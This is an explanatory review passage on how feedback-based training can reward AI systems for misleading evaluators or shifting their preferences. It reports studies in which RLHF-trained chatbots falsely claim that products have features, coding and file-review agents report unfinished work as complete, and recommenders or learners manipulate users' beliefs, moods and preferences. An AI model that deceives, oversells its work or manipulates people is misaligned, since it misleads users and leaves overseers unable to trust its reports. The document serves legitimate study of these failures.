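According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluation has such limits too. The first author pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges did not see the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper never explained the restriction. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the learner's inputs, although the learner received part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the design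 from the table.

The reply is partly persuasive, since a rater with three minutes cannot read 5,000 tokens. But unlike the reward model, she can look up a quotation. The reply also doesn't justify training the learner without the text, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally train a model on questions it had no way to answer.

The reanalysis covers only one of the three set-ups and includes no new human study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged the corrected model. Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days. For programming, they only inspected the data and code. They found that about a third of the prompts had lost some text, and that a 384-token cap on the learner's output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

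The human measurements still show that people with little time approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs, although the models had trained only against automatic rewards. The paper's larger claim, that this happens under ordinary RLHF, has lost much of its support. The programming experiment holds up better than the reading experiment, because the learner received most problems in full and a correct program always earned the reward. The reading experiment is better understood as an extreme case of partial observation, where the reward model receives an argument but nothing to check it against. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly standard training produces misleading behavior.

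### Feedback after the consequences

Giving the reward model the story helps when the story contains the facts needed to judge the answer. Advice is harder to judge, because its value depends on what happens after the person follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them.

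The researchers scored the customer's decision by its true utility. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option without the required feature scores −1. A suitable choice scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one scenario, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438 respectively, so buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. Option B cost \$1,010, with no resolution listed. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

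In ordinary RLHF the evaluator rates the advice right after the conversation, so the rating depends on what she expects to happen. Let $U(s)$ be the utility she can expect if the true state of the world is $s$. Her immediate rating reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is her belief after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. Liang and colleagues instead have a second model, the simulator, play out the customer's decision and its result before the evaluator gives feedback. The rating then reflects

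$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s)]$$

where $W$ is the simulator's picture of the world. If the simulator works without access to the chatbot's claims, the chatbot cannot improve the simulated television by describing it well. The simulator may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by adding to its errors.

Training used a large language model both as the customer giving feedback and as the simulator. With one common training method, immediate feedback led to an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Feedback given with hindsight led to a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

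Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in a mock online shop. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
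|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better on average by buying nothing, though nothing in the first row suggests that one chatbot is worse. Their ratings dropped by more than a point when they learned the facts, while ratings of the other chatbot did not drop. The disclosure test predicts such a drop for the belief route.

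### How much depends on the simulator

The method depends on how well the simulator predicts consequences, rather than on how well the evaluator does. Liang and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. A weak simulator was therefore good enough in a shop where each product has eight listed features. This does not show that it would be good enough for medical or career advice, and they concede that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

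They also prove that looking further ahead helps. If reward loses value by a factor $\gamma$ with each step into the future, ignoring everything after step $N$ changes the difference in value between two outputs by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for an evaluator who sees nothing beyond the conversation and about 0.05 for one who sees 50 steps. This bound covers how far ahead the evaluator sees, but not whether the simulator shows her the right future.

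In most runs, the simulator also gave the evaluator only partial hindsight, meaning that she learned about the product she had bought but not about the others. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The chatbot said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, which did have adjustable racks, so the evaluator saw nothing wrong in hindsight. Showing her every option's features would have exposed the false claim.

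The experiment also relies on simulated customers responding as real people would. In a separate check, the majority choice of 30 people matched the large model's preference in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios from one artificial shop are a small sample.

### Claims that stop following the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told customers. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. The researchers rewrote the shopping scenarios so that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. The table shows how often the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

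| What the chatbot could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

One possible explanation is that training damaged the model's grasp of the facts. To test it, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about each product and took the probability $p$ it gave to a statement as a measure of its belief. They then compared $p$ with $y$, which is 1 if the chatbot told customers that the statement was true and 0 if it told them it was false:

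$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |\operatorname{corr}(p, y)|$$

The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if the two are nearly unrelated. A systematic liar would also score near 0, because its claims would reliably contradict its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's multiple-choice answers still carried information about the products, but its statements to customers depended less on that information.

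Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering in an answer was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before RLHF and 0.89 after. For claims made without evidence, the associated loss was 0.58 before and 0.53 after, which is not a significant change. These figures are less reliable than those in the table because another language model decided which answers paltered, and human judges agreed poorly with one another about such labels.

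In both studies, "RLHF" means training small models on a simulated customer's immediate satisfaction, with no reward for accuracy. That choice partly explains the size of the effect. When the researchers tested the same kind of model on 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, the four types of misleading language they tracked increased by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

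### Agents that report unfinished work as done

By 2026 the models in daily use were much stronger than the ones in these experiments, and many worked as agents that carry out long tasks and then write a report. For most users, the report is the main evidence of what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of which files the models had opened. The files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle, and the prompts did not pressure the models to hide anything.

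In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The standard was lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: in 52.8% the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

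Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but they had warned their users. The researchers had designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates don't represent agent work in general.

Records of ordinary use are consistent with this. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, 69.3% of the claims the researchers could classify overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed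 to run. Resolving such a problem took the user another 4.3 messages on average.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate for the same collection of sessions, with severe overselling in 1.8% of them. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in a report, however small. The rate of severe overselling was only 0.1% in a second collection, so it also depends heavily on whose sessions are counted.

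Overstatement seems to be rarer where someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer-service tasks that agents had failed. The agents reported success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the phone or account. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, and Advani wants more settings of this kind before calling the difference causal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports from experience that models oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

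None of these measurements shows that training on evaluators' judgments caused the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may have rewarded convincing reports over honest ones, which would be the belief route. They also suggest that the behaviour could have arisen without any grader being misled. If the training tasks were so easy that models always finished them, training never taught the models to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done.

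The most direct evidence for the first explanation comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly admitted in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed very difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the file-review tests were still misleading.

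## A recommender that changes what its user wants

In the cases so far, evaluators kept their standards but misjudged whether the work met them. A learner can also raise its score by changing the evaluators' standards. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, can do this unusually directly. Their users are also their evaluators, since clicks supply the reward, and what people watch can change what they want to watch later.

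*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, a user who dislikes conspiracy videos. If the recommender shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them.

### A reward function for each state of mind

The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set $\Theta$ of conditions that the person might be in:

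$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The variable $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything about them that affects how they judge the system's actions. An action can now change the person as well as the world. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so Bob can rate the same video differently before and after his conversion.

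The paper defines $R_\theta$ informally as whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from a person in state $\theta$. Such methods don't separate preferences from beliefs, emotions and biases, so $\theta$ covers all of them. By this definition, a man's reward function changes when he has eaten breakfast and no longer wants his assistant to serve it. The paper concedes that hunger and new information should probably not count as changes in reward, but argues that nobody knows how to filter them out reliably.

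Combining changes of preference with changes of belief makes it unclear which route the recommender used on Bob. His preferences may have changed, so that he now enjoys conspiracy stories for their own sake. Or he may want accurate videos as much as ever and now believe that these are accurate, in which case good evidence could bring him back. The recommender has the same incentive in both cases, but the remedies differ. There is some reason to suspect a change of belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, for at least two months.

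### When influence starts to pay

Bob gives conspiracy videos −100 points before his preferences change and +100 afterward. The scores for doing nothing come from another of the paper's examples, which has the same mathematical structure.

| Action | Old Bob's mark | New Bob's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy videos | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose training adds up the marks that Bob gives at each step, according to how he feels at that step. Old Bob judges the first batch of videos, so it costs 100 points. New Bob judges every later batch, and each earns 100. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the totals are

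$$U_{\text{influence}} = -100 + 100(H-1), \qquad U_{\text{nothing}} = 10H$$

| Horizon | Always show conspiracy videos | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Influence starts to pay at a horizon of three steps. (An appendix table in the paper lists it as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both the main text and this arithmetic.)

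If Bob disapproved more strongly at first, the result would only come later. With a first mark of −1,000 instead of −100, influence would become worthwhile from step 13. The paper proves a similar result for deterministic settings with two reward functions and irreversible influence. In these settings, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the person's long-run average mark is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it.

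If old Bob tried to rule out influence at any horizon by giving a low enough mark, new Bob could raise his own marks in reply, and the two would go on lowering and raising their marks forever.

Adding up the marks also assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his preferences change. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. After being influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The learner earns more by influencing her because she then marks more generously, even though she prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after.

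### No policy suits both Bobs

Old Bob doesn't want conspiracy videos even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while new Bob wants them even if he later changes back. Over three steps, old Bob would score a constant supply of the videos at −300 and inaction at +30, while new Bob would score them at +300 and −300. The paper calls such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

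Most readers will side with old Bob. The marks for doing nothing came from a different example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100. After exercising, she rates it +100 and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even on days when she will be too tired to want it. In this case, many people would side with the later Diana, though others would call the nudges paternalistic.

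Both stories have the same numbers and transitions, so no formula that uses only these can both protect Bob and nudge Diana. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### Scoring by present, final or initial preferences

Training methods make part of this decision by default, because it matters when the person gives feedback.

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly score each action $a_t$ by the person's preferences at that step, as in the calculation for Bob:

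$$U_{\text{present}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

A chatbot would have a similar objective if its developers trained it to maximize the thumbs-ups a user gives over a whole conversation. A system can also change what a user wants without persuading her. In a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a player at first likes only delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whatever she does more of. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked handling onions. A robot partner rewarded for her enjoyment could therefore increase its reward by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions.

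Another option is to score the whole interaction by the person's preferences at its end, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_H$. RLHF resembles this, because evaluators usually judge a clip or an answer after seeing all of it. The idea is attractive because people often know better afterwards. But with Bob, the recommender now gets more reward by influencing him at a horizon of one. If it shows him the videos, he becomes new Bob and gives them 100 points, whereas if it does nothing, he gives that 10.

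The hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers is less useful when a recommender changes what its user wants. A customer who learns that her television lacks 8K resolution can correct her rating because she still wants 8K. Bob might not correct his, because he would look back with the preferences that the recommender gave him.

The third option is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, $\theta_0$. This resembles fitting a reward model once and then training a system against it over long interactions. It protects old Bob, because later changes in his preferences don't affect how the system is scored. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers fit the reward model, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his old self by chance. The paper calls this reward lock-in. In another of its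 examples, a therapy chatbot has a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns when the reward model is fitted. The chatbot encourages these patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state will ask to stay there.

An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also change what they want and leave them in a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his initial preferences favor having his assistant motivate him to become one. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and would give that life −10 points at every step. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences. The change is a side effect of the life he wanted, and scoring the assistant by his initial preferences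 doesn't account for his later unhappiness.

These matches between objectives and training methods are approximate. RLHF resembles scoring by final preferences if each word of a chatbot's answer counts as a step, but it resembles training with a horizon of one if each full answer does. Also, the person who labels a conversation is often not the person who had it, and then the incentive is to influence the labeller.

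### Why a shorter horizon is not always safer

Developers might remove some kinds of influence by keeping horizons short. A system that needs ten steps to change someone's mind cannot do so in training that covers only five. A short horizon can also leave too little time for influence to make up the reward it loses at first, as happened with Bob at a horizon of one or two.

But a short horizon leaves out harm that comes later. Suppose an honest headline earns 2 points a day. A clickbait headline earns 3, but leaves the reader so disillusioned that the next day's headline earns nothing. A recommender that maximizes one day's points would choose clickbait. Over two days, however, starting with clickbait earns 3 points, while starting with an honest headline earns at least 4. The paper's own clickbait example works the same way, and the paper notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly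 to avoid clickbait.

The longer horizon helps only if it moves forward each day. If scoring stops after day two, the best plan is an honest headline followed by clickbait, which earns 5 points because the user's disillusionment on day three doesn't count. A recommender that looks two days ahead each morning would choose the honest headline every time.

Lengthening the horizon to remove one kind of influence can also make another kind more rewarding. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might plan far enough ahead to form addictive habits in its users, or to drive away those who are hard to please. Influence does not always become more rewarding as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, it is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards.

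It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time but aimed for the longest viewing session. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its latest version, it learns which videos lead to more viewing later. The paper argues that under idealized conditions the system ends up with the same policy as one trained directly over the long horizon. In practice, poor predictions and a changing audience would weaken this effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

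### Five other objectives

The paper compares eight objectives in all. The table shows the five that remain.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | The system leaves him alone | It still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained present | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | The system leaves him alone | Inaction is often the only option |
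| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | The system leaves old Bob alone but keeps feeding new Bob | It chooses clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One version of the person whom the designers consider right | It depends on which Bob they choose | They may choose badly, and Derek's problem remains |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | The system leaves him alone | Inaction is often the only option |

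The last objective, which the paper calls ParetoUD, requires a policy $\pi$ to be at least as good as inaction by every reachable reward function:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The system never has to compare old Bob's points with new Bob's, which avoids the problem of the generous marker.

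The rule allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But Diana, when tired, objects to being nudged, so her trainer must stay silent.

Every objective on the list either permits influence that seems wrong in at least one example or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. This doesn't rule out a better objective. The examples are also tiny, with marks that the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

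Several of the objectives also require a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a news feed because it has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper uses ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by upvotes would show it anyway, but describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

### Influence that people ask for

A student hires a tutor partly to become interested in things that bore her now, and a patient may go to therapy to stop wanting something he wants now. A system that never changed anyone's preferences would be useless for either purpose.

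DR-MDPs can represent such wishes only indirectly, because their reward functions score the system's actions but not changes in the person's preferences. A person can rate tutoring highly, but can't say that the tutor may change her tastes by showing her good books but not by flattering her. The paper suggests adding preferences about influence itself. It also notes that people help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes should count, and expresses hope that AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

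Keeping people as they are can be harmful too, and it can happen without any reward for it. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values $V$, and the assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of them, which it updates at a rate $\lambda$. Because the assistant acts on its estimate, it pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$. The user also learns from experience which values suit current conditions, $E$, at a rate $w$. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the equations are

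$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \lambda (V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} - V_t = \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t)$$

If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the estimate eventually trails the user's values by $v/\lambda$. The pull towards this outdated estimate makes the user trail behind conditions by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

For example, if $w$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence is 10 steps behind. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the lag is 30 steps. An assistant that updates its estimate faster reduces the lag.

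Users in this model also rely more on an assistant that agrees with them, whether or not either is adapting as the world changes. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that alignment should adapt over time instead of holding people to their past values. However, they assume the assistant's influence on its user rather than measure it, and their "optimal" values are the ones that work best in current conditions. They acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be the moral choice.

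### Do evaluators' preferences actually move?

Lasting change in evaluators is hard to observe because most feedback comes from short, isolated interactions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They altered a language model's internal activations to produce five versions. The warmest joked, shared things about itself and claimed to have feelings, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

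After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen by about as much for the others. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two groups and stayed stable.

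Attachment did not fade in the same way. People were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by about 6 points averaged over the month, and this difference grew. These versions also strengthened people's intentions to seek AI companionship. Yet people felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions. The month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

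Evaluators' responses therefore change with exposure, but whether a learner gains from this depends on what its developers reward. Warmth brings less reward over time if they reward ratings, but it may bring more if they reward return visits, because people can want to continue something they enjoy less. Kirk and colleagues also note that the brief ratings typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Warmth is already common. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth was rising, with the median 2025 model a little over a quarter of the way from their unaltered model to the warmest version.

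The study does not show the preference route, because the researchers set the model's behaviour and no learner trained on the participants' reactions. Participants also rated a new conversation each time instead of rating the same one again, so a lower rating could mean that their taste had changed or that they had run out of things to talk about. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so that part may have been a temporary reaction to the end of the study.

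People who want the same things can also give different feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin in one clip, and makes three moves straight towards the goal in the other. The first clip has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. But its detour will leave the vehicle 5 points behind by the time it reaches the goal, so the second clip shows better driving. Someone who wants the vehicle to earn as many points as possible could reasonably choose either clip, depending on whether they think they are being asked about the points earned so far or the decisions made.

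Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one reading or the other without changing what they wanted. Showing people the relevant totals and training them in how to judge both worked well. The effect of training disappeared when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because the process had tired them. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some readings in some settings.

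The researchers did this openly, to make feedback fit the assumptions of the training software. But their results complicate attempts to detect a change in preferences from ratings alone. If an evaluator starts to favour a different kind of output, her preferences may have changed, or she may be answering a different question. A learner that words its own requests for feedback might be able to exploit this, although the experiment did not test such a learner.

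## Raters whose fatigue, mood or attention shifts while they work

A rater's fatigue, mood and attention change over a working day. Her preferences stay much the same in that time, though a month of conversations may change them. Developers often buy preference labels from contractors who judge many answers in a row, sometimes on distressing subjects. If the raters' condition affects which answers they choose, it also affects the reward.

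In the state-dependent Bradley-Terry formula of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y \mid s) - r(x, y' \mid s)\big)$$

where $r(x, y \mid s)$ is the score that answer $y$ has for her while she is in that state. The training data rarely include $s$, so the reward model learns from an average over whatever states the raters happened to be in.

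### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and gets two equally good answers, one that reassures and one that gives practical advice. Rested raters choose each half the time, and one label in five comes from a tired rater.

If tiredness makes half of these raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose reassurance and the other half 15 points less likely, the average stays at 50%. If it makes all of them 15 points more likely, they choose reassurance 65% of the time, and the average rises to $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 53\%$. Collecting more labels reduces the random error but not this shift.

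| Number of independent labels | Typical random error | Shift shared by tired raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3 points |

In general, if a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters whose choices have shifted by $\delta$, the average shifts by $f\delta$. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly scores the reassuring answer higher by $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12 points. This lead is small for one pair, but it may recur across thousands of prompts, and training can enlarge its effect. If training reaches its optimum, a lead of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a lead of 0.12 makes the odds 3.3 times as high.

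The shift can persist even if the tired raters don't influence one another. But if they share an employer, a schedule and a supply of upsetting prompts, their errors will tend to be correlated, which makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones, so the typical random error is about 7 points, which would easily hide a shift of 3. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters.

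Random errors can also do some damage. Suppose rested raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, but one label in five comes from tired raters who guess at random. The recorded preference for that answer falls to 74%, and its lead in log-odds shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The preferred answer still scores higher, but the learner gains less reward by producing it.

### A hypothesis and an audit plan

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, with no evidence yet that any rater's labels have shifted in this way. They start from documented psychological strain among content moderators, who often work under similar arrangements. Under such strain, they suggest, raters come to favour answers that comfort at once and validate without conditions. They make five predictions:

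- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material they have read.
- The comforting style is strongest in a model's answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in its answers to factual questions.
- Models trained by different workforces under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- With distressed users, affected models do more validating for each suggestion of help or coping strategies.
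- On prompts that could call for either support or a safety refusal, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively.

Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it requires rating histories that companies keep private. The others are about the finished models, and they could also come true if a company deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort distressed users.

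The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts, only to check whether the measures of comforting style work. It could not isolate the effect of human fatigue, because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model. The usual test of a reward model, whether it predicts labels held back from training, would not reveal that effect either. If the same tired raters produced those labels, the reward model would score well by reproducing their bias.

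### Who brings the state about

In the bereavement example, the raters are tired because of their working conditions, not because of the learner. Once the reward model favours reassurance, the learner can exploit that tiredness by producing the style the raters overvalued, even if no tired person ever reads its answers. A learner could also change a rater's state itself, for instance with flattery or exhaustingly long answers. This earns reward only if the learner's output does change the rater's state and training credits the learner with the ratings that follow.

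Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, provide a model with both features. A person reads a text as the learner writes it and passes through hidden internal states, such as amusement or frustration. At step $h$,

$$u_h \sim w_h(\tau^u[h-1],\, s_h,\, a_h), \qquad o_h \sim e_h\big(r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)\big)$$

Here $s_h$ is the text so far, $a_h$ is what the learner adds and $u_h$ is the person's internal state. That state changes according to the rule $w_h$, which depends on the whole history $\tau^u$, including the person's earlier states. $r_h$ is the person's satisfaction, and $o_h$ is the feedback they give, such as a thumbs-up.

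Suppose a learner can open with a plain answer, which earns 2 points, or a joke, which earns 1. The joke amuses the reader 80% of the time. An amused reader gives the next message 5 points, and any other reader gives it 3. The plain opening earns $2 + 3 = 5$ points in total, while the joke earns $1 + 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 5.6$ on average. A learner scored on the total would therefore open with the joke, although it would choose the plain answer if it were scored one message at a time.

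The learner never has to observe the reader's mood. Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy's average total reward stays the same if we replace $w_h$ with the probability of each internal state given only the visible conversation. A learner can therefore discover from feedback alone that certain openings lead to higher marks later.

They present modelling hidden states as a way to speed up learning and improve alignment, and they design algorithms whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The best policy is defined as the one with the highest total satisfaction, but the model does not separate satisfaction with an answer from satisfaction due to a good mood. The same guarantees would therefore cover learning to manipulate the reader's mood wherever that raises total satisfaction.

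### An agent that played badly when its trainer went quiet

Human trainers also lose interest. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes that people training agents with key presses give plenty of feedback at first and very little later. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues) tested whether an agent could hold its trainer's attention by misbehaving.

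University students taught agents to play Tetris by pressing one key to reward the placement of a piece and another to punish it. One group trained a reactive agent, which tended to choose worse placements when its trainer gave less feedback. The agent's measure of feedback weighted recent moves so heavily that it dropped from 1 to 0.2 if a student who had responded to every piece skipped one. A second group's agents always made the move they predicted to be best. A third group's agents made bad moves on a schedule copied from another student's session, so those moves did not depend on how often their own trainer gave feedback.

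Across all the students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. The agents that never misbehaved learned to play better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the agents on a copied schedule (p = 0.024).

Knox and colleagues then looked only at students who had trained their agents reasonably well, reasoning that misbehaviour means little in an agent that always plays badly. This left 36 of the 79 students, only 10 of whom had reactive agents. In this group, the reactive agents received more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1) and the reactive agents did not play better. Li and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that such an agent can elicit more feedback, but they don't mention how weak that result was.

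The researchers programmed this trick into the agents, which did not learn it themselves and were not rewarded for getting extra feedback. At most, the experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can affect how attentive its evaluator is. Openly appealing to the trainer may work better. Li and colleagues report that, in their earlier research, agents received more feedback and ended up performing better when they showed trainers how they compared with other people's agents.

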